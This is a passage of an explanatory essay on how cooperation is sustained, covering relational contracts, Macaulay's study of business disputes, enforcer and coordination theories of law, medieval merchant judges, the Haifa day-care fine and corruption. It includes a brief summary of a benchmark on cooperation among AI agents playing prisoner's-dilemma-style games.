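A rival can't win these customers by charging 10.20, because customers can work out that the rival would then earn more by cheating. New firms will still want a share of the premium, so they compete by spending on advertising and other assets that would be worthless if they lost their customers. With 1,000 sales a period, the premium in the example is just enough to repay an initial outlay of 10,000. Klein and Leffler argue that customers can treat such spending as a sign of good quality, even if the advertisements contain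 no information about the product, because it shows the firm expects to stay in business long enough to earn the money back.

They also found the basic idea in Adam Smith, who observed that goldsmiths and jewellers earned more than equally skilled workers because people trusted them with precious materials.

Employers can make a similar promise to their workers. Suppose a firm offers a bonus for good work, but no court could judge whether the work was good. Once the work is done, the firm can save money by calling it mediocre. Jonathan Levin's *Relational Incentive Contracts* (2003) showed that the difference between pay after good results and pay after bad ones can't exceed the combined future value to both sides of staying together rather than separating. If they produce 20 more a year together than apart, that value is 180 at δ = 0.9 but only 30 at δ = 0.6. How they divide the 20 doesn't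 affect the limit, because they can use the fixed salary to shift income between them.

Levin also showed that when the firm sees results but not effort, the best arrangement can be as simple as offering the same terms every year, with a salary and a single bonus for results above a cutoff. But if only the firm can judge the results, it must lose something by giving a bad report, because otherwise it would give one every year. The relationship must therefore sometimes end after bad results, which wastes some of its value. Similarly, partners who see only noisy signs of each other's actions must sometimes stop cooperating even though nobody has cheated.

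### How businesses settle disputes

Macaulay interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms, mostly in Wisconsin, to find out how much businesses relied on contracts. The businesses planned large and unusual deals carefully. For the $65 million sale of the Empire State Building, for example, more than 100 lawyers produced a 400-page contract. But for routine orders, the buyer would send a form with conditions in small print on the back, the seller would reply with a form whose conditions contradicted them, and both would file the papers without reading them. One packaging manufacturer checked a sample of its orders from 1953 to 1956 and found that 60 to 75 percent each year had no agreed terms or no binding contract.

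Even when businesses had a contract, they seldom used it to settle a dispute. By law, a buyer who cancelled an order owed the seller its expenses and its lost profit. Yet all ten purchasing agents Macaulay asked expected to cancel freely and to pay only for major expenses such as scrapped steel. If something went wrong, they telephoned the other side and worked out a solution. One said that "one doesn't run to lawyers if he wants to stay in business." None of the 12 purchasing agents and 10 sales managers Macaulay asked had been involved in a case that went through trial.

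Many of the reasons are familiar from repeated games. Sellers wanted further orders, and purchasing agents gossiped about bad suppliers. Salesmen and purchasing agents had often known each other for years. They also shared the norms that people should keep their commitments and stand behind their products.

The exceptions fit the same explanation. The most common business contract cases in the appeal courts may have been those brought by dealers, such as car dealers, after manufacturers cancelled their franchises. These dealers had no future business to protect, and many had lost a lot of money, so they had little to lose by suing.

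Macaulay called his study preliminary. He didn't choose the firms at random, and many of them made machinery. The law may also have mattered even though lawsuits were rare, because a penalty that always deterred cheating would never appear in court records. Macaulay points out that two people negotiate differently when both know that one of them has a legal right, even if neither mentions it.

### How a better contract can destroy an informal one

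The penalties considered so far make a breakdown worse for whoever cheats. Other contracts make it more comfortable. Suppose a formal contract covers part of what Ann and Ben do for each other, and secures each of them 2 points a round even if they no longer trust each other. Like the other ways of earning a living described earlier, the contract raises their fallback payoff from 1 to 2, so the patience they need rises from

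(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2 to (5 − 3)/(5 − 2) = 2/3.

If their patience lies between those two levels, the contract leaves them worse off. Promising each other never to use it wouldn't help. Neither would believe the promise, because both can foresee that they would want the contract if cooperation broke down.

Baker and colleagues modelled this effect with a firm and a worker whose effort raises the chance of a good result. The firm can promise an informal bonus based on its own judgement of the result. It can also offer a formal bonus, enforceable in court, based on an imperfect measure of the worker's real contribution. If the firm ever refuses to pay the informal bonus, the worker will accept only formal ones from then on.

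The next table applies their formulas to one of their numerical examples, in which a good result is worth 1 to the firm and the interest rate is 8 percent. The possible gain is the value of the work minus the cost of the worker's effort, at the best level of effort.

| Share of the possible gain from the formal bonus alone | Largest informal bonus the worker can believe in | Share of the possible gain with both bonuses |
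|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.69 | 91% |
| 24% | 0.74 | 95% |
| 40% | 0.40 | 78% |
| 52% | 0 | 52% |
| 80% | 0 | 80% |

Below 24 percent, the formal bonus alone would not produce enough to match what the worker could earn elsewhere, so a firm that broke its promise would lose the worker. In this range, a better measure makes the relationship more valuable without giving the firm a fallback, so the worker can believe the promise of a larger informal bonus.

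Above 24 percent, the firm could break its promise and still employ the worker at a profit. Each improvement in the measure makes breaking the promise more attractive, and at 52 percent the worker can't trust the firm to pay any informal bonus. Together they then achieve little more than half the possible gain, down from 95 percent with a much worse measure. The improvement would make them better off only if the formal bonus alone could achieve more than 95 percent.

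### When the two support each other

The top two rows of the table show that formal and informal contracts can also be complements. In the published version of the article, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1994) describe a more extreme case, in which neither kind of contract is profitable alone but the two together are. The welding-equipment manufacturer Lincoln Electric has used both. It paid workers by the piece, and in a typical year half their pay came from a bonus based on managers' judgments of their cooperation, dependability and new ideas. Lincoln's example shows that strong formal incentives need not drive out informal ones, though one successful firm isn't enough to show that the two reinforced each other.

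Evidence from more firms points the same way. In 2002, Laura Poppo and Todd Zenger published a survey of managers who bought information services from outside suppliers. Managers with more detailed contracts also reported closer informal cooperation with their suppliers, and both were associated with greater satisfaction. This may partly be because managers are likely to take more care over both the contract and the relationship when a deal is important.

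Judging by the calculations with Ann and Ben, the evidence may be mixed because many contracts both help and harm informal agreements. They make an agreement less tempting to break, but they also raise the payoffs after it breaks down, which weakens the reason to keep it. Suppose a contract raises the fallback payoff from 1 to 2 but also takes 1 point off the gain from cheating a cooperator. Ann would then gain 1 point by cheating and lose 1 in every later round, so the patience needed is 1/2, the same as with no contract. If the contract took off 1.5 points, the patience needed would fall to 1/3.

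People also build relationships because they have no contract to rely on. Brown, Falk and Fehr (2004), in *Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions*, compared laboratory markets with and without a third party who enforced contracts. With enforcement, traders mostly made public offers and didn't mind whom they dealt with. Without it, most made private offers to particular partners, and many formed long relationships on their own. They punished poor quality by ending the relationship. In the successful relationships, quality was high and both sides shared the gains generously. This fits Klein and Leffler's argument that a partner who earns well has more to lose by cheating. An enforced contract can secure good quality without a relationship, so the experiment doesn't show that enforcement harmed anyone.

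*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared contracts with other ways of sustaining cooperation among AI agents. Six language models, instructed to maximize their own points, played the prisoner's dilemma and three similar games. On a scale from 0, if everyone cheats, to 1, if everyone cooperates, they averaged 0.07 in single encounters. Contracts, under which players agreed on payments to each other that depended on their moves, raised the average to 0.80. Mediators, which are programs that players can let move for them, raised it to 0.70. A mediator can, for example, cooperate only if every player has delegated to it. With repeated play against the same partner and an 80 percent chance of another round, the average was 0.59. Reputation, with a new partner each round, produced an average of 0.32 when players saw their partner's recent moves, and 0.23 when they also saw how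 the partner's earlier partners had behaved. In theory, contracts, mediators, repetition and the fuller kind of reputation can all sustain complete cooperation in these games. The ranking depends partly on the models, and newer models have since surpassed them. The design also favoured contracts, because the software verified every move and made every payment at no cost to the players.

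## Legislation, courts and those who enforce them

A contract binds only the people who agree to it. If a tannery pollutes a river that supplies a thousand households, a contract would need a thousand signatures, and each household would gain by leaving the others to bargain and pay. Legislation binds the tannery, and any tannery that opens later, without their consent.

A legislature can also change what people know and when they know it. People who seldom meet again need far less patience to cooperate if everyone learns who cheated, so a public register of unpaid debts can achieve as much as a heavy penalty. If a seller must disclose a house's defects before the sale, the buyer can walk away instead of having to sue afterwards.

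Licences give people something to lose. Suppose Ann earns 2 points a round more with a licence than without one. At δ = 0.9, her future use of it is worth 18 points. Even if the authorities catch only one cheat in five, she can expect to lose 3.6 points by cheating, more than the usual gain of 2. The licence works like a deposit, but she doesn't have to put any money down.

The people who enforce rules, for example by keeping a register or revoking a licence, have interests too. Rutten (1997), in *Anarchy, Order, and the Law*, considers the remedy associated with Thomas Hobbes, a ruler who fines everyone who fails to cooperate, and points out that a complete model would also have to explain what the ruler does. Wolitzky divides recent attempts to explain enforcement into two groups. Some treat law as a special kind of punishment, carried out by police, judges or gangs who have means that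 ordinary people lack. Others treat it as a special kind of message, such as a ruling or decree, that coordinates what everybody does.

### Law as a sanction

Acemoglu and Wolitzky assume that enforcers are as selfish as everyone else and that they lose something by punishing people. For example, suppose ten citizens decide in every round whether to help maintain a flood wall. Each citizen's work is worth 1 point to each of the other nine and 1 point to an enforcer, who does no work on the wall but can give up points to hurt those who shirk. The enforcer's share could also be a salary that the citizens pay in taxes. Let δ be 0.5.

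Without an enforcer, the citizens can only threaten to stop working if anyone shirks. A citizen who loses c points by working gets 9 − c in every round if she does her share. If she shirks, she gets 9 once and nothing afterwards. So the threat works only if c is at most 4.5.

The citizens can do better with an enforcer. He punishes a shirker once, and in the next round everyone works as before. If he fails to punish, nobody ever works again. He gets 10 points a round from the citizens' work. At δ = 0.5, all later rounds together count as much as one round now, so he is willing to lose up to 10 points to punish a shirker.

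It might seem best to use both threats, so that the other citizens also stop working for a round after someone shirks, while the shirker makes amends by working alone. That would cost the shirker another 4.5 points. But it would also cost the enforcer 4.5 points, so he would spend only 5.5 on the punishment. The table shows how much a shirker loses in total:

| Shirker's loss per point the enforcer spends | Enforcer alone | Enforcer, and others stop work for a round |
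|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 15.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 7.25 |

Acemoglu and Wolitzky proved that if every point the enforcer spends on punishment takes at least one point from the shirker, citizens should leave punishment entirely to the enforcer. If punishment is less effective, citizens may need to add some pressure of their own. Punishing the same offence over several rounds doesn't help, because someone who is still being punished has less reason to go back to work.

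In this model, the police deter citizens, and they keep doing their job because they fear that citizens will otherwise stop cooperating. Taken literally, the model implies that citizens would stop cooperating the first time a police officer ignored an offence. Acemoglu and Wolitzky therefore also consider a hierarchy in which each level of enforcers punishes the one below, and only those at the top answer to the citizens.

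An enforcer also makes cooperation less vulnerable to accidents, because a citizen's mistake ends cooperation only if the enforcer then fails to respond. If each has a 1 percent chance of making a mistake, the chance that both do is 1 in 10,000.

The model implies that large, patient groups gain the most from appointing an enforcer. This fits a historical comparison that Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite from Avner Greif, who argued in 1994 that the merchants of Genoa, who relied on public institutions, coped better with expanding trade than the Maghribi traders, who relied on each other.

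### Law as coordination

Hadfield and Weingast object that most theories of law assume either that some authority can already impose penalties or that people have a natural taste for obeying rules. The first assumption leaves out the problem of building a legal order where no such authority exists, and the second doesn't explain where the taste comes from.

In 2012, they proposed a model without police. Suppose Ann and Ben both hire Carla in every round. Each pays her 10 points in advance for a job that is worth 16 points to that customer if she does it well and nothing if she doesn't. A good job costs her 6 points. With each customer, she has a chance to skimp in one round out of eight, but never with both in the same round. Boycotts last one round, and the discount factor δ is 0.9.

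If Carla skimps on Ben's job, she saves 6 points. If only Ben boycotts her, she loses 4 points in the next round, which are worth 3.6 today, so she skimps. If Ann joins the boycott, Carla's loss is worth 7.2 points today, so she does better not to skimp. But Ann and Ben have different ideas of what counts as a bad job, neither can judge the other's complaints, and Carla can't predict what will trigger a boycott.

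Hadfield and Weingast add an institution that classifies Carla's conduct as wrongful or not and publishes its rulings. It might be a court, a merchants' guild or village elders, and it can't punish anyone. Ann and Ben now both boycott Carla after every ruling against her, and she can work out in advance what to avoid.

Ann still has to give up a round of dealing with Carla over a job that did Ann no harm. Each job has a one in eight chance of being bad, so hiring Carla is worth 4 points a round to Ann even without deterrence, and she loses those 4 points when she joins a boycott. If the rulings always match her own idea of a bad job, deterrence then brings her another 2 points a round, or 18 in all. If they match it only a quarter of the time, she gains 4.5, which is still more than she gives up. If she stayed out of the boycott, Ben and Carla would conclude that she no longer found the rulings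 worth supporting, and the threat of a boycott would no longer deter Carla.

This gives the institution a reason to have features that philosophers associate with the rule of law. Its rules must be public, or Carla couldn't follow them. They must also be stable and apply to everyone, because Ann gives up something today for protection under the same rules later. With thousands of customers, however, others might not notice whether Ann joined the boycott, so she would have less reason to join.

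Kaushik Basu, whom Wolitzky places in the same group, argues more generally in *The Republic of Beliefs* (2018) that a new statute doesn't change anyone's possible moves or payoffs, so it can work only by changing expectations. Before a speed limit is passed, a police officer can already stop fast drivers, and they can already ignore her. After it passes, drivers expect her to stop them, and she expects her superior to discipline her if she doesn't. In Basu's view, any behaviour that a law can bring about was already an equilibrium without it.

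### Force or agreement?

Acemoglu and Wolitzky could accept much of Basu's argument, since their enforcer also acts only because of how he expects others to respond. But they treat law as a sanction, so a lawless group needs someone who can punish cheats at little loss to himself, whereas Basu treats law as coordination, so the group's members can already punish cheats and need to agree on whom to punish.

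Some of the evidence described earlier supports the coordination explanation. Swedish drivers switched sides of the road smoothly once they had a date for it. In Herrmann and colleagues' experiments, players in every city could punish cheats, but punishment did little good where many players used it against cooperators. Rutten describes the leopard-skin chief, who traditionally settled disputes over cattle in parts of East Africa. He had no power to enforce his decisions, but both sides accepted them, partly out of respect and partly because other people would punish anyone who didn't.

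A boycott has little effect on a trader who plans to cheat once and disappear, so someone must be able to catch him or seize his goods.

Courts can also both punish offenders and inform their communities. In a model that Wolitzky describes, Matthew Jackson and Yiqing Xing assume that fines are limited but that news of a conviction may reach the offender's own community, which then shuns her. Suppose Ann gains 2 points by cheating a stranger, and the fine is only 1. If there is a 30 percent chance that her neighbours hear of the conviction, and she would lose 5 points without their help, she can expect to lose 2.5 points in all, so the court deters her even though the fine alone would not.

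### Merchant judges without police

Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, asked why medieval merchants would obey a judge who couldn't pursue them once they left town. In their model no two traders ever meet twice, and nobody knows how a partner has behaved before. Without a judge, everyone cheats. With one, each round goes as follows:

1. Before dealing, a trader can pay the judge to look up whether her partner has left an earlier judgment unpaid.
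2. If both have consulted him and neither has an unpaid judgment, they deal honestly. Otherwise both cheat, which here amounts to refusing to trade.
3. A trader who is cheated can pay to bring a complaint, but only if she consulted the judge beforehand.
4. The judge investigates and awards damages against a proven cheat.
5. The cheat pays or refuses, and the judge records any refusal.

With the usual payoffs, suppose that consulting the judge costs 0.5 points and complaining costs 1. A trader in good standing earns 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 a round, while one with an unpaid judgment earns 1. The damages must then meet three conditions:

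- They must be at least 2, or it would pay to cheat and compensate the victim.
- They must be at least 1, or victims wouldn't complain.
- They can't exceed 1.5δ/(1 − δ), what a good record is worth from the next round on, or cheats would refuse to pay.

When the discount factor δ is 0.9, any award between 2 and 13.5 points works. An award of 20 would deter nobody, because a cheat would rather lose his reputation than pay it, and victims who foresaw this wouldn't complain. The system can work whenever δ is at least 0.57.

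Traders consult the judge for selfish reasons. If they don't, they can't complain, so their partners will cheat them. Consulting him also keeps cheats out of the market, which benefits everyone else. If all goes well, nobody cheats and the judge hears no complaints, so traders pay only the 0.5 for consulting him.

A dishonest judge could demand a bribe from a trader by threatening to report an unpaid judgment that doesn't exist. Milgrom and colleagues found an equilibrium in which this threat fails, even if the victim can't tell anyone about it. Traders expect a judge who has taken one bribe from them to demand another every time. A trader who pays therefore expects to gain nothing from future honest trade, so her best option is to cheat her current partner and leave the damages unpaid. That brings her at most 3.5 points more than staying out of the market for a round. If she refuses the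 bribe and stays out, she keeps her record, which is worth 1.5δ/(1 − δ). She refuses if δ is at least 0.7, and the judge gets neither a bribe nor his fee.

Milgrom and colleagues thought a different bribe would be the hardest to prevent, and they left the problem unsolved. A trader who really does have an unpaid judgment can pay the judge to hide it, cheat the next partner and share the proceeds, and the only person with a reason to object doesn't know about the bribe.

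Milgrom, North and Weingast concluded that states later took over contract enforcement mainly because they could do it more cheaply, not because it had been impossible without them. If officers can seize a defaulter's goods, traders don't have to pay to check each other's records before every deal.

The Champagne fairs, the centre of European trade for much of the thirteenth century, partly inspired the model. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, reply that public courts enforced contracts there. The counts of Champagne ran four levels of courts and, from the 1170s, appointed special wardens for the fairs. By the 1260s the wardens could fine merchants, confiscate their goods and jail them. Town and church courts also heard merchants' cases, and competition for these cases gave the courts a reason to judge fairly.

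The counts protected trade because it earned them large revenues. When a nobleman robbed some moneychangers in 1148, the count demanded compensation and complained that such attacks meant "the ruin of my fairs". His interest in enforcement resembles that of the enforcer in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model. But the counts also used boycotts. In the 1240s, after men from Piacenza kidnapped and robbed merchants on their way to the fairs, the count threatened to ban all Piacenza's merchants from the fairs unless the victims received compensation.

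Milgrom and colleagues' model shows that a judge can sustain trade without police if traders are patient enough and the judge has good information. The fairs are poor evidence that a judge ever did so on a large scale because, as Milgrom and colleagues mention, they jailed cheats and controlled who could enter, so merchants didn't need to ask a judge about everyone they met.

### Laws that nobody reports

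Police see few offences themselves, so they depend on other people to report them. Daron Acemoglu and Matthew Jackson model this in *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws* (2017), assuming that people prefer to behave similarly to those they deal with. Someone who keeps the law has a reason to report a partner who breaks it, but lawbreakers don't report each other. If a law bans what most people do, few will report violations, and even people who would otherwise have complied may ignore the law.

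A simplified example shows how a law that relies on people reporting each other can stop deterring them. Suppose breaking the law is worth 2 points and the fine is 5, but offenders pay it only if their partner is law-abiding and reports them. If half of all people break the law, the expected fine is 2.5 points, so complying is the better choice. If 70 percent do, the expected fine falls to 1.5 points, and breaking the law becomes the better choice. The tipping point is 60 percent, where the expected fine equals the 2 points gained by breaking the law.

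Suppose ten equal groups of drivers travel at ten different speeds, from 1 to 10. A speed limit of 3 immediately makes 70 percent of drivers offenders, and soon everyone ignores it. A limit of 6 affects only 40 percent, who slow down. If drivers' habits then settle evenly between 1 and 6, the government can lower the limit to 3. Only half of all drivers now exceed the new limit, so this time drivers obey it. Acemoglu and Jackson likewise found that tightening a law gradually can succeed where an abrupt change would backfire.

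Evidence from western Kenya suggests that officials depend on local people to call them in. Edward Miguel and Mary Kay Gugerty, whose study Wolitzky describes, read the minutes of school committees there. Village chiefs had the same authority everywhere, but ties between neighbours differed. In ethnically mixed areas, committees were less likely to press parents who were behind on school fees or to recommend that the village chief visit them, and the schools raised less money.

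A government could avoid the conflict by writing existing norms into law, as the legal scholar Jonathan Macey proposed. Rutten objects that some existing norms are bad, and suspects that the worst ones might attract the most political support.

### When a fine becomes a price

Even a law that people accept can fail if they interpret the penalty in a way that was not intended. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents often collected their children late and a teacher had to stay behind. The researchers counted late arrivals for four weeks, then introduced a fine in six randomly chosen centres and removed it after twelve weeks. The fine was 10 shekels, a little under $3, for each child collected at least ten minutes late. A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour.

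| Average late arrivals per centre per week | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–16, with the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after its removal | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Gneezy and Rustichini's main explanation is that the fine gave parents information. The day-care contract stated the closing time but no penalty for lateness, so parents could only guess what would happen if they were late too often. For all they knew, the owner was strict enough to expel a child. When she announced a small fine, parents concluded that nothing worse would follow, and they still believed this after the fine ended.

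Suppose a parent thinks one more late arrival carries a 1 in 50 chance of expulsion, and would pay 1,000 shekels to avoid expulsion. The expected penalty is 20 shekels. A fine of 10 shekels that rules out expulsion halves the expected penalty. The earlier calculations with contracts assumed that a penalty adds to whatever already deters people, but here the fine replaced a stronger deterrent.

In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues describe another explanation, in which the fine turned the teacher's extra time into something parents could buy. A parent who had felt guilty about imposing on her could now feel that paying the 10 shekels made up for it. The result fits both explanations, but the gradual rise over several weeks fits the first slightly better, since parents seemed to be testing what the centres would tolerate.

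The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein doubted the finding. Bet On It's *Revenge of the Game Theorist* quotes him as complaining that behavioural economists accept "intuitive and 'sexy' results" without enough criticism. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) repeated the experiment in ten centres whose managers had agreed to let Rubinstein call them with questions. Late arrivals again rose in the six centres with a fine and stayed high after it ended. This time the researchers tracked each family, and found that the families that had been late most often at the start increased their lateness the most.

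The rise in late arrivals in Haifa doesn't mean that fines usually backfire. Gneezy and Rustichini themselves expected a very large fine to keep parents punctual. When a French city began fining late parents, late arrivals did not rise as they had in Haifa. The French fine depended on the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the city could still expel a child as a last resort. The city had also consulted parents and explained how lateness affected the staff, so it isn't clear which of these differences mattered.

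### Enforcers for sale

Heavier fines make bribes more tempting. Suppose an officer catches Ann, who faces a fine of 8 points. Both gain if she pays him anything less than 8 to overlook the offence. If his superiors catch and dismiss one bribe-taker in ten, his job must be worth at least 80 points to him to keep him honest. At δ = 0.9, he must therefore earn about 8.9 points a round more than he could elsewhere. With a fine of 2.5, he would need only about 2.8 more. An officer close to retirement, like a mayor in a last term, has less to lose.

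Acemoglu and Wolitzky argue that corruption adds no new difficulty to their model. An enforcer punishes cheats because citizens would otherwise stop cooperating, and the same threat would keep him honest if they also stopped cooperating after he robbed them or took a bribe. This requires citizens to notice his misconduct as easily as they would notice a failure to punish. Robbery victims know who robbed them, but both parties to a bribe have reasons to keep it secret.

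Powerful people may also be partly exempt from the law. In a later model by the same two economists, which Wolitzky summarizes, an elite decides how severely the state can punish its own members. The elite can gain by accepting stricter punishment, because ordinary people have more reason to cooperate when the elite must cooperate too. But the elite gains less from this when the state is already good at coercing ordinary people, so a stronger state may be slower to apply the same law to everyone.
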